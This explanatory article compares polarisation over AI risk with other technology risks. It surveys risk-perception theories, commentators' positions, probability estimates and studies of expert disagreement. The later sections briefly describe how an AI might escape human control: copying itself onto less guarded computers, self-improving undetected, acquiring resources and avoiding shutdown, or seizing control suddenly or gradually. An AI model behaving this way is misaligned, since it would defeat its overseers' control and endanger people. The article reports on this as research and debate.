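# Polarisation over AI risk compared with other technology risks

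## How division over a risk is measured and explained

Polarisation is the division of opinion into opposed groups. The dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) runs from everyday harms, such as fraud and lost jobs, to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Some people who write and speak about AI think the danger is small or manageable, while others think it is grave. Each side says the other is badly wrong, and observers ask whether the wider public will split along party lines, as Americans have over climate change. There have also been public disputes over vaccines, social media, nuclear power, genetically modified food and nanotechnology, but only some of them divided the parties. Most of the surveys that allow a comparison are American, so the parties are usually the Democrats and the Republicans.

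### What "polarised" can mean

People use the word "polarisation" for at least four situations. Experts on a hazard can reach opposite conclusions about it. Commentators can form camps, with their own heroes and nicknames for the other side. Political parties can take opposite sides in their platforms and votes. And the public can split by party, so that how someone votes helps predict how worried they are.

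Any one of these divisions can occur without the others. A few hundred writers can quarrel bitterly over a subject that most voters have never thought about. Climate scientists largely agree that human activity is warming the planet, but American voters are sharply divided over it. American scientists are far more confident than the American public that genetically modified food is safe, yet *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) counts it among the risks that cause no cultural conflict in the United States.

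The usual measure of a public split is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. It is easy to read but leaves out a good deal, including whose views changed. In *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) describe a large asymmetry over race, with Republicans polarising early and thoroughly while the largest number of Democrats stayed neutral or even conservative until recently. They also stress that only some supporters of each party polarised, which a party average hides.

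The gap is also separate from the overall level of concern. If 80% of both Democrats and Republicans call a risk serious, concern is high and the gap is zero. If 40% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans do, concern is low and the gap is 30 points.

Affective polarisation is dislike of the people on the other side, as distinct from disagreement with their views. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party from 0 to 100. Shanto Iyengar, Gaurav Sood and Yphtach Lelkes argued in 2012 that the mutual dislike of American partisans was only loosely connected to their views on policy. Two people can give the same estimate of a danger and still despise each other's side. Especially among commentators, insults are easier to see than how much people disagree.

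### From a gap to a correlation

A pollster's choice of cut-off can make a gap appear or vanish. Take two invented groups of 100 people each, who say how serious they think some risk is:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious | 60 | 20 |
| Somewhat serious | 20 | 60 |
| Not serious | 20 | 20 |

Adding the first two rows gives the share who answered "at least somewhat serious", which is 80% in each group, so there is no gap. The share who answered "very serious" is 60% in one group and 20% in the other, a gap of 40 points. Both results are accurate, but neither alone shows that the groups agree the risk is real and disagree about how bad it is. When two surveys seem to conflict over whether a risk divides the parties, the answer options are the first thing to check.

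Academic studies more often report a correlation, r, which measures how closely two variables move together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1. It equals the covariance of the two variables (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations.

For two groups and a yes-or-no answer this is simple. Code membership of group A as 1 and of group B as 0, and code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Write p1 for the share of group A who say yes, p2 for the share of group B, and p for the average of the two. If the groups are the same size, the covariance works out at (p1 − p2)/4. The standard deviation of group membership is 1/2, and that of the answers is √(p(1 − p)). So:

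r = (p1 − p2) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

For "very serious" in the example, p1 is 0.6, p2 is 0.2 and p is 0.4, so the denominator is 0.98 and r is about 0.41. For "at least somewhat serious", the numerator is zero, so r is zero.

When the average share is one half, the bottom of the fraction equals 1, so the correlation equals the gap. A split of 60% against 40%, for example, gives r = 0.20. The same gap gives a stronger correlation when the average share is further from one half. A split of 55% against 45% gives r = 0.10, but 15% against 5% gives r = 0.17.

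Researchers also square r to get the "share of variance explained", which can mislead readers because squaring makes large divisions look small. The 40-point gap in the example explains about 17% of the variance, and a substantial split of 61% against 39% explains about 5%.

### Why some hazards frighten people: the psychometric paradigm

The earliest of the main explanations is about hazards and hardly about people's politics. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues published *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, for which members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. In this approach, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on the same scales, and researchers then work out which qualities make a hazard feel risky. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated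 the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could.

Participants rated the risk on nine scales, each from 1 to 7. They judged whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well scientists know it, and whether skill or care can avert it. They also judged whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread "on the level of a gut reaction", and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

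The researchers then averaged the answers for each hazard. The scales overlapped heavily. In the 2013 data, people tended to judge involuntary hazards uncontrollable too (a correlation of 0.80 in size), and dread went with fatality (0.75). Factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated scales, reduced the nine scales to two factors. In the 1978 study, the dread factor covered catastrophic, fatal and viscerally frightening risks, and the unknown factor covered new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood ones. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), published in *Science*, brought this work to a wide scientific readership and argued that regulators need to know how people think about risk if their policies are to work. By then, dread also covered lack of control and an unequal spread of risks and benefits. In the 2013 data, involuntariness also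 weighed more heavily in the dread factor.

The two factors help explain some judgements that seem odd. Cars kill far more people each year than nuclear power does, but the 2013 participants gave nuclear power a risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, on a scale where each person's least risky item scored 10. Nuclear power averaged 5.28 for dread, and motor vehicles 2.56. The ranking of hazards was also stable, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the 1978 risk judgements and those of 2013.

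The paradigm therefore predicts the level of concern. A new, uncontrollable and possibly catastrophic technology should worry people, but the two factors do not imply that it should worry Democrats more than Republicans, or the reverse.

The original design would have made such a difference hard to see anyway, because the League had little political variety. Fischhoff and colleagues described it as a generally liberal, environmentally minded group. Averaging also hides disagreement. In 2013 handguns had the highest risk score, 77, but when participants said how many times safer each item would have to be, the average for handguns was about 1, meaning no change. Fox-Glassman and Weber take this to mean that people find the present level of risk acceptable. That may be true, but an evenly divided group could produce the same figure. The average is geometric, so if one person wants the risk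 cut to a quarter and another would accept four times as much, their answers average to exactly 1.

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, turned the point about averages into a general objection to the psychometric paradigm. His *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996) estimates that the paradigm explains only about 20% of the variance in perceived risk, and calls its apparent success a "statistical illusion". A correlation across 30 averages can look very strong, with nuclear power both more dreaded and rated riskier than bicycles, without showing that a person who dreads nuclear power more than the neighbours do also rates it as riskier than they do. Sjöberg's *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that the many studies with the same finding do not strengthen the case, since almost all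 of them used the same method.

In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) accept that averaging inflates the relationships, but point out that most studies that dropped the averaging also changed the question from why hazards differ to why people differ. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) found that the classic factors may explain individuals' perceptions of risk better than critics had supposed. The paradigm seems decent at predicting which hazards alarm people, but weaker at explaining why people disagree about the same hazard.

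### Who worries, and about what: cultural theory

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky treat disputes over danger as disputes over how society should be run. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan explains this theory and its difficulties at length in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*.

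Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is the degree to which people depend on one another. People fend for themselves and compete where group is weak, and value solidarity where it is strong. "Grid" is the degree to which rank, sex, age or office determines what a person may do. High grid goes with a hierarchical outlook, and low grid with an egalitarian one.

Ways of life shape perceptions of risk through blame. Calling an activity dangerous invites restrictions on it and censure of the people who do it, so people notice dangers that discredit ways of life they dislike and overlook dangers that would discredit their own. Individualists play down industrial hazards because taking them seriously would mean limits on commerce. Hierarchists play them down because such hazards reflect badly on the competence of the people in charge. Egalitarians already distrust industry as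 a source of inequality, so they readily believe that it is dangerous. On this theory, a risk should divide people when blaming someone for it would discredit one way of life and vindicate another, and not otherwise.

Douglas thought the psychometric researchers had missed this, and criticised Slovic for work that took no account of political conflict. That is a fair description of the 1978 design.

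Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky held that people adopt beliefs about risk because those beliefs sustain their way of life. Many social scientists reject such "functionalist" explanations because they seem to give a collective the power to arrange its members' thoughts. The outlooks in the theory have also been hard to measure. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, built the first questionnaire scales from surveys in San Francisco and Oakland, with a separate scale for each outlook. Later researchers found that answers within a scale were often only weakly correlated, and that the same person could score high on two supposedly opposed outlooks. The theory gives no definite prediction about what someone who is both a hierarchist and an egalitarian will fear.

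### Cultural cognition

Kahan and collaborators, including Slovic, tried to join the two traditions. They replaced Dake's scales with two continuous ones, from hierarchy to egalitarianism and from individualism to communitarianism, so each person can be placed at a single point on a map. Respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives".

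They also replaced the functionalist explanation with a psychological one. Cultural cognition is the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's own group, and its main mechanism is what Kahan calls identity-protective cognition. People get status, friendship and self-respect from their groups. A belief that clashes with the group's puts those at risk, so people have an unconscious motive to avoid it. They seek out evidence that supports the group's view, accept it easily and look for flaws in other evidence. Two opposed groups given the same balanced information may therefore end up further apart.

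The motive also affects whom people regard as experts. *What is the “science of science communication”?* (Kahan, 2015) describes an experiment in which a large sample of Americans read about eminently qualified scientists and judged whether each was an expert worth listening to. Half saw a given scientist argue that a risk was high, and half saw the same scientist argue that it was low. People tended to accept the scientist as an expert when the position matched the one common in their own cultural group. An earlier national survey of 1,800 Americans is also consistent with the theory. White men tend to rate environmental risks lower than women and minorities do, and Kahan reports that this difference came entirely from white men with hierarchical values, who, according to the theory, have the most status to lose if industry is to blame.

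The theory predicts that only some risks will divide political groups. The groups hold similar views on the safety of medical X-rays, artificial sweeteners and power lines, and Kahan reckons that the risks that do not divide people outnumber those that do by orders of magnitude. People ordinarily learn what science knows from trusted members of their own group, and because every large group has plenty of well-informed members, the groups converge. They divide when a factual question acquires "antagonistic cultural meanings" and a position on it becomes a sign of loyalty to the group. Greater knowledge does not then bring the groups together, and on climate change the most science-literate members of opposed groups disagree the most.

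This prediction is clear, but it doesn't help a forecaster tell beforehand which risks will become badges of group identity. Kahan names two ways this can happen, chance (more issues and more groups mean more collisions) and deliberate provocation for strategic gain. Neither shows which risk will be next. Christiansen and Hallsson call the question of why certain risks become contested "to a large extent, unanswered", and mention the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), where missteps by the manufacturer apparently set off the dispute. They treat cultural cognition as an explanation of important exceptions. For most risks, they think an older explanation works, in which people rely on mental shortcuts, such as judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and those who know more science agree more with scientists.

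The measures are also American, as Douglas herself said, and Kahan suspects that they would perform poorly if simply translated. He argues in their defence that the same underlying values need different questions in different countries. That is reasonable, but it means that researchers can learn little about Sweden or Brazil from these scales until someone adapts the questions to each country.

### Is 5% of the variance too little?

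A common objection to both cultural accounts is that worldviews explain very little. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, cites a survey of mainly European studies in which worldviews accounted for about 5% of the variance in perceived risk, and only 7% after correcting for the unreliability of the scales.

Since Dake's scales might work better in the United States, Sjöberg gave the original American version to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. The scales' correlations with people's concerns about society were similar to those Dake found. But across 36 concerns, the pattern of correlations for the individualism scale was almost the exact reverse of the pattern for an ordinary scale of liberal policy views (r = −0.98), which suggests that Dake's worldviews may largely be left-right political views. Kahan reports that the newer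 scales predict several risk perceptions better than ideology does. The two findings concern different questionnaires, so neither refutes the other.

The largest pooled estimate is close to Sjöberg's. *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions* (Xue, Hine and colleagues, 2014) combined 67 results covering 15,660 people. Egalitarians tended to see more environmental risk (r = 0.25), while hierarchists and individualists tended to see less (r = −0.18 and −0.17). Fatalism, a fourth outlook in some versions of the theory, was not significantly related to perceived risk (r = 0.03). Xue and colleagues call these effects "quite modest".

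Explaining 5% of variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If two equal groups gave yes-or-no answers, that correlation would mean 61% of one group and 39% of the other said yes. This conversion overstates the gap, because worldviews and risk ratings are matters of degree. If both follow a bell curve and an analyst splits each at its midpoint, the same correlation produces a gap of about 14 points. Either gap would be easy to see in an opinion poll.

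The 5% is also an average over many hazards, and cultural cognition gives no reason to expect most of them to divide people. Xue and colleagues found that the effects varied with the type of hazard. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, which drew on 25 polls and 171 academic studies, found that values, worldviews and political orientation predicted belief in climate change far better than education or knowledge did. So the 5% is probably right as an average but a poor guide to any single contested risk.

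Sjöberg rightly warns that comparing only the most ardent egalitarians with the most ardent individualists can make a weak relationship look strong. A chart of two extreme groups shows little about the people in between.

### Identity or prior belief?

A harder dispute is over what the experiments show. In one, which Christiansen and Hallsson describe, Kahan and colleagues gave people a small table of invented results and asked which conclusion it supported. When the table was about a skin cream, fewer than half read it correctly, and people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. When it was about gun laws and crime, liberals were good at reading it if it showed that gun control had worked and bad at reading it if it showed the opposite, while conservatives were the reverse. With this version, skill with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited the reader's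 side.

Kahan argues that people were protecting their identities. Critics, including Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, object that the two sides also started with different beliefs about the facts, and that even a person with no group loyalty would examine more closely a result that contradicts everything they have read. Party and prior belief are correlated, so an experiment that sorts people by party also sorts them by prior belief.

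Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, shows when this objection holds. Suppose one person thinks it 80% likely that a technology is dangerous, another thinks it 20% likely, and both read a study that they consider twice as probable if the danger is real. The first moves up to 89% and the second to 33%, so they still disagree, but both have moved in the same direction. Different prior beliefs alone therefore do not move people in opposite directions if they agree on how strong the evidence is. But prior beliefs can reasonably affect that judgement too, because a study that contradicts well-supported beliefs is more likely to contain a mistake. Many of the experiments measure only this kind of judgement, such as whether a person is an expert or whether a table shows what it seems to show, and do not record whether anyone changed their mind.

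Kahan's best reply is a nanotechnology experiment in which most participants had heard little or nothing about the subject but still divided by worldview after reading about it. This rules out settled opinions about nanotechnology as the explanation, but not a general belief that new industrial technologies usually turn out well or badly, which is also a prior. To separate the effect of priors from that of protecting one's identity, a researcher would have to make identity matter more for some participants than for others while holding their factual beliefs constant. Until then, there is good support for the claim that people process evidence in line with their group, but much less for the claim that they do so to protect their standing in it.

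### Amplification and party cues

Two other explanations put more weight on what people hear. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) sought to explain why hazards that experts consider minor can cause great public alarm and real economic damage. They proposed that news of a hazard passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaign groups and circles of friends, each of which can amplify or weaken the signal. The public's response then affects sales or regulation, for instance, and these effects start a new round of news.

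The framework predicts the level of concern, much as the psychometric paradigm does, but attributes it to communication. It predicts division only if different groups listen to different stations and those stations treat the hazard differently. If everyone hears the same alarming news, everyone's concern should rise. The framework's weakness is that it allows for both amplification and its opposite, so almost any outcome fits after the fact. Kahan also doubts explanations that rest on news coverage, because editors cover what audiences already want to hear about. Heavy coverage may therefore be a result of public concern as much as a cause.

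A party cue is a signal from politicians or partisan media about what supporters of a party think. Few voters have time to study a technical risk, and it is easier to adopt the position of a party they trust. The political scientist John Zaller explained how this shapes public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* in 1992. When leaders of both parties back the same position, attentive voters on both sides move towards it. When the leaders split, attentive voters follow their own side and move apart, while people who ignore politics hardly move. A risk should therefore show little partisan gap, however frightening it is, if the leaders agree on it or say nothing about it.

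Here too cause and effect are hard to separate, since politicians may take up a position because their supporters already hold it. People can also divide over an issue without a new cue from political leaders. Schmidt and colleagues find that American partisans have polarised across whole domains of policy rather than one issue at a time. A new risk that resembles an old dispute over regulation might therefore divide them before any leader takes a position on it.

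Party cues and cultural cognition both predict the widest split among the best-informed people, so finding that pattern does not help to choose between them. The timing of the split might help. If a gap between the parties' supporters opens only after their leaders take opposite sides, that favours party cues, but if the gap was already there, something else must have caused it. Only surveys that repeat the same question over several years can show whether the gap or the leaders' disagreement came first.

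## How commentators divide over AI risk

Pessimists accuse optimists of dismissing the existential risk from AI, and optimists respond that pessimists overstate it. A third group says that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring and lending decisions.

### Pessimists, optimists and critics of extinction talk

Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, is among the pessimists. He wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die" in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In posts that appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he said the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Some critics suspect AI companies of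 talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, then warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

At the other end, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), arguing that AI is not a living thing with drives shaped by evolution. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the supposed threat was "complete B.S." The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are milder. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that, like electricity, it will have large effects that arrive slowly because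 firms and institutions take decades to adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

The third position became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models. They objected that the harms of AI are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations".

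*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects accusations from both sides. Critics of extinction warnings accused the pessimists of putting probabilities on catastrophe without evidence, having too narrow a range of backgrounds to speak for humanity, and helping the companies that do the harm to recruit staff. The pessimists replied that the critics preferred insults to arguments, and that fixing only present harms might be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

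### Why two camps are too few

Headlines often reduce the debate to "boomers" against "doomers", but Gebru and Bender fit neither group. They share LeCun's doubts about runaway superintelligence, but they distrust AI companies as much as many pessimists do. Bristow and colleagues found that researchers who study present harms and researchers who study extinction risk agree on a good deal. Both groups think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same regulations. They disagree mainly about how likely an uncontrollable AI is, and about whether to prioritise the worst-off people today or the greatest number of people, including future generations.

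The pessimists also disagree with one another. Some expect AI systems to seize control suddenly, while others expect people to hand over the economy, culture and government bit by bit until they cannot take them back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenario for assuming that society would not seriously resist. Pessimists differ over what to do as well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, continues to build the technology although he has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

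Other ways of sorting commentators produce different groups. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) divides people into those who expect extinction, those who expect whoever first builds advanced AI to dominate everyone else, and those who expect AI to replace a lot of human work without upending civilisation. Someone who fears a Chinese or American monopoly on AI is neither a boomer nor a doomer in the usual sense.

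Published estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI vary widely, with no obvious point at which to divide them into two camps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures of 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 50% for Holden Karnofsky, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, 10% for Vitalik Buterin and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun.

The figures also don't all describe the same event. The 46% next to Christiano's name comes from a 2023 post, where it covered every way humanity might irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, Christiano put an AI takeover at 22%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, is at 10–20% in this list and 50% in *The three main doctrines*. Some estimates are also conditional. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation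 or coordinated slowdown (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Comparing two people's numbers is therefore not enough to tell whether they agree.

### Where the arguments part

Commentators' arguments may be a better guide to how they divide than labels or numbers. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find the exact points on which optimists and pessimists disagree by studying the Lex Fridman podcast, where researchers, executives and critics talk about AI for two or three hours at a time. The study first appeared in 2025, and its September 2026 version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

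Language models did most of the reading. DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude each summarised what a guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the two summaries and wrote a final one. The same three models then split each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, producing 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from 364 guest appearances. In 76% of cases, the argument needed at least one premise the guest never stated, which the models added on the assumption that the guest was being coherent.

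Each premise is one of five types:

- A factual premise is about what is or was the case, such as that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.
- A forecast is about what will be the case, such as that superintelligence will emerge gradually.
- A causal premise is about what leads to what, such as that good AI systems can be used to stop rogue ones.
- An evaluative premise is about what is good or bad, or what standard to apply, such as that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
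- A definitional premise is about what a word covers, such as that a claim nobody can test is speculation and not science.

Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and dropped the pairs in which both came from the same guest, which left 9,182. They then used the models to judge whether one person could hold both conclusions in each pair, and the answer was no for 82% of them. The figure was 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships, so on those subjects the two sides were often talking about different things.

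The models then looked for the premises that clashed, and marked a clash as a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others. If clashes simply followed what people talk about, their types would match the types of premise in the arguments. On existential risk they do not:

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
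| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional (the remainder) | about 5% | about 4% |

Facts are the most common type of premise in these arguments but a fairly small source of conflict. Forecasts are rare, but they are more than twice as common among clashes as among premises. On jobs, forecasts make up 47.8% of the roots of disagreement, since the main dispute is whether new work will replace the old as it did after earlier inventions. Of the three topics, relationships are the only one where values and definitions were more common among clashes than among premises, because people argue over whether an artificial companion can count as a real one. That sample is small, however, and the difference could be due to chance.

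The study also gives another reason to doubt the division into camps. In 174 of the 1,047 conclusions that touched on more than one topic, the stance (optimistic, pessimistic or neutral) differed between topics. The roboticist Sergey Levine, for example, argued that present systems are dangerous because they are unreliable and people misuse them, not because they are too capable. The models coded that as optimism about existential risk and pessimism about reliability.

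### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun and Yampolskiy appeared on different episodes and did not respond to each other, so pairing them illustrates both the method and its weaknesses well.

LeCun concludes that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually rather than in a single event. Engineers would first build systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, much as they refined turbojets over decades without first discovering a general law of jet safety. He also sees little reason for anyone to give machines the drive to dominate that social animals have. Because many actors will have AI at once, he argues, good systems can counter bad ones, just as new defences have often met new dangers in the past.

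Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, any more than anyone can build a perpetual motion machine. He argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. In his view, mathematical verification never reaches full certainty, least of all for a system that rewrites itself and can store parts of its code elsewhere. He adds that people can recover from ordinary security failures but would have no second chance after extinction.

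The models identified seven disagreements and classified three as root disagreements. The first is a forecasting question, whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question, whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a rogue one. The third, which the models labelled factual, is whether the long record of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody survives. The models classified the other four disagreements, including the one about turbojets and perpetual motion, as consequences of the first.

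Koçak and colleagues conclude that LeCun and Yampolskiy do not clash over values, since both regard extinction as unacceptable. That conclusion seems hasty, because the two may differ partly over how much risk a person should accept without a guarantee, a question of values that is missing from the seven clashes. LeCun says the risk is manageable and Yampolskiy says permanent safety cannot be guaranteed, but both statements can be true at once, as they are of air travel. Some of what is attributed to the forecast also probably does not depend on it. Even if LeCun convinced Yampolskiy that superintelligence will come slowly, Yampolskiy could still say that nobody can verify a system that rewrites itself.

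Another pair in the study, Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, have a more basic disagreement, largely about what kind of argument should count as evidence. Andreessen objects that extinction arguments yield no testable predictions and are contradictory, because they involve machines clever enough to destroy the world but dumb enough to follow rules blindly. Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario in which an AI finds security flaws, copies itself onto less guarded computers and improves itself there undetected.

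### What one podcast and three language models can show

The study covers far more argument than a person could compare by hand, and its main pattern on existential risk is unlikely to be due to chance. But its data come from one host's guests, on a show that leans towards science and technology. Guests who think mainly about discrimination or labour might disagree about different things. The thousands of pairs also come from only 193 conclusions, though the researchers allowed for this in their margins of error.

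Humans checked only part of the process. Two doctoral students read 30 of the summaries, which models had written, and accepted without reservation 196 of the 200 arguments that the models had extracted from them. In a version from seven months earlier, the same summaries had yielded 109 arguments, so how finely the models divide a conversation into arguments depends a good deal on the software and instructions. For the later steps, including sorting clashes into types, the researchers mainly report how often the models agreed with each other. The LeCun comparison shows why a human check on those steps would be useful.

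Unstated values are the hardest for a text-based method to catch. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models did recover values that speakers left implicit, which made up 42.5% of all the evaluative premises. They also think their results would look different if cultural values drove disagreement over risk. But in Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, values shape what people believe about the facts, so the theory predicts a debate full of rival forecasts and causal claims. The podcast study shows where the stated arguments differ, and the researchers make no claim about why anyone came to hold them.

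### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical to find out what divided them. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues recruited 11 of each. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

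The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing online and by video. The central question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
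| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group lowered its estimates of AI risk a little, and the sceptics hardly changed theirs. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the continued disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

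The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points. Their worked example shows why even a good crux narrows the gap so little. Someone who starts at 25% sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of an answer that would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 25%, and the more likely answer changes the estimate by only 4.7 points.

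The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low human well-being. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Some sceptics thought even a 1% risk of extinction would be high. The remaining disagreement came partly from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

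This fits the podcast study fairly well, since neither found much open conflict over moral values. But the organisers chose the 22 participants for their disagreement, and the group met in 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. The result is good evidence that well-informed people can understand each other and still disagree, but weak evidence about how many such people there are.

### What AI researchers expect

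The best-known survey of AI researchers on this subject is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts has led since 2016. In its 2023 round, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Half of the answers were 5% or less, so the other half must average at least 27% for the mean to reach 16.2%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of these researchers don't fit well in either camp. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of these net optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely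 good outcomes.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey. Headlines had reported its median as a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, although the question also covered permanent disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the method is.

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. Before an event at Harvard, the organisers put nearly the same question to their audience, and the average answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who attend an event on existential risk tend to worry about it already, and partly to changes in wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

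A newer survey asked AI researchers what should happen, and more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, Sandle reported in November (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). That is a striking view for researchers to take of their own field, but it does not show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because a researcher who puts the chance at 2% might well want to slow down.

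### Can anyone test "dismissing" and "overstating"?

Both charges can mean that someone has misjudged the probability of a catastrophe, or that they argue badly. An outsider can check how well a writer argues by seeing whether they answer the other side's arguments or just mock them. Probability estimates are much harder to check, because a catastrophe would happen only once and might leave nobody alive to compare the estimates with the outcome.

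Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would not settle the disagreement either. The sceptical forecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned ones gave it 80%, so after 77 years of waiting, the evidence would favour the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.25. It would count much more strongly against an extreme estimate. Someone who gave a 99.9% chance of catastrophe by 2100 would have given survival a chance of one in a thousand, and the same evidence would favour the sceptics over that person by almost a thousand to one.

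Commentators on each side point to the other's failed predictions. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) uses Hinton's failed forecast that AI would replace radiologists to illustrate what "doomerism" gets wrong. Errors on the other side are just as easy to find. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress by AI in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was right. One example can't show which group is generally more reliable.

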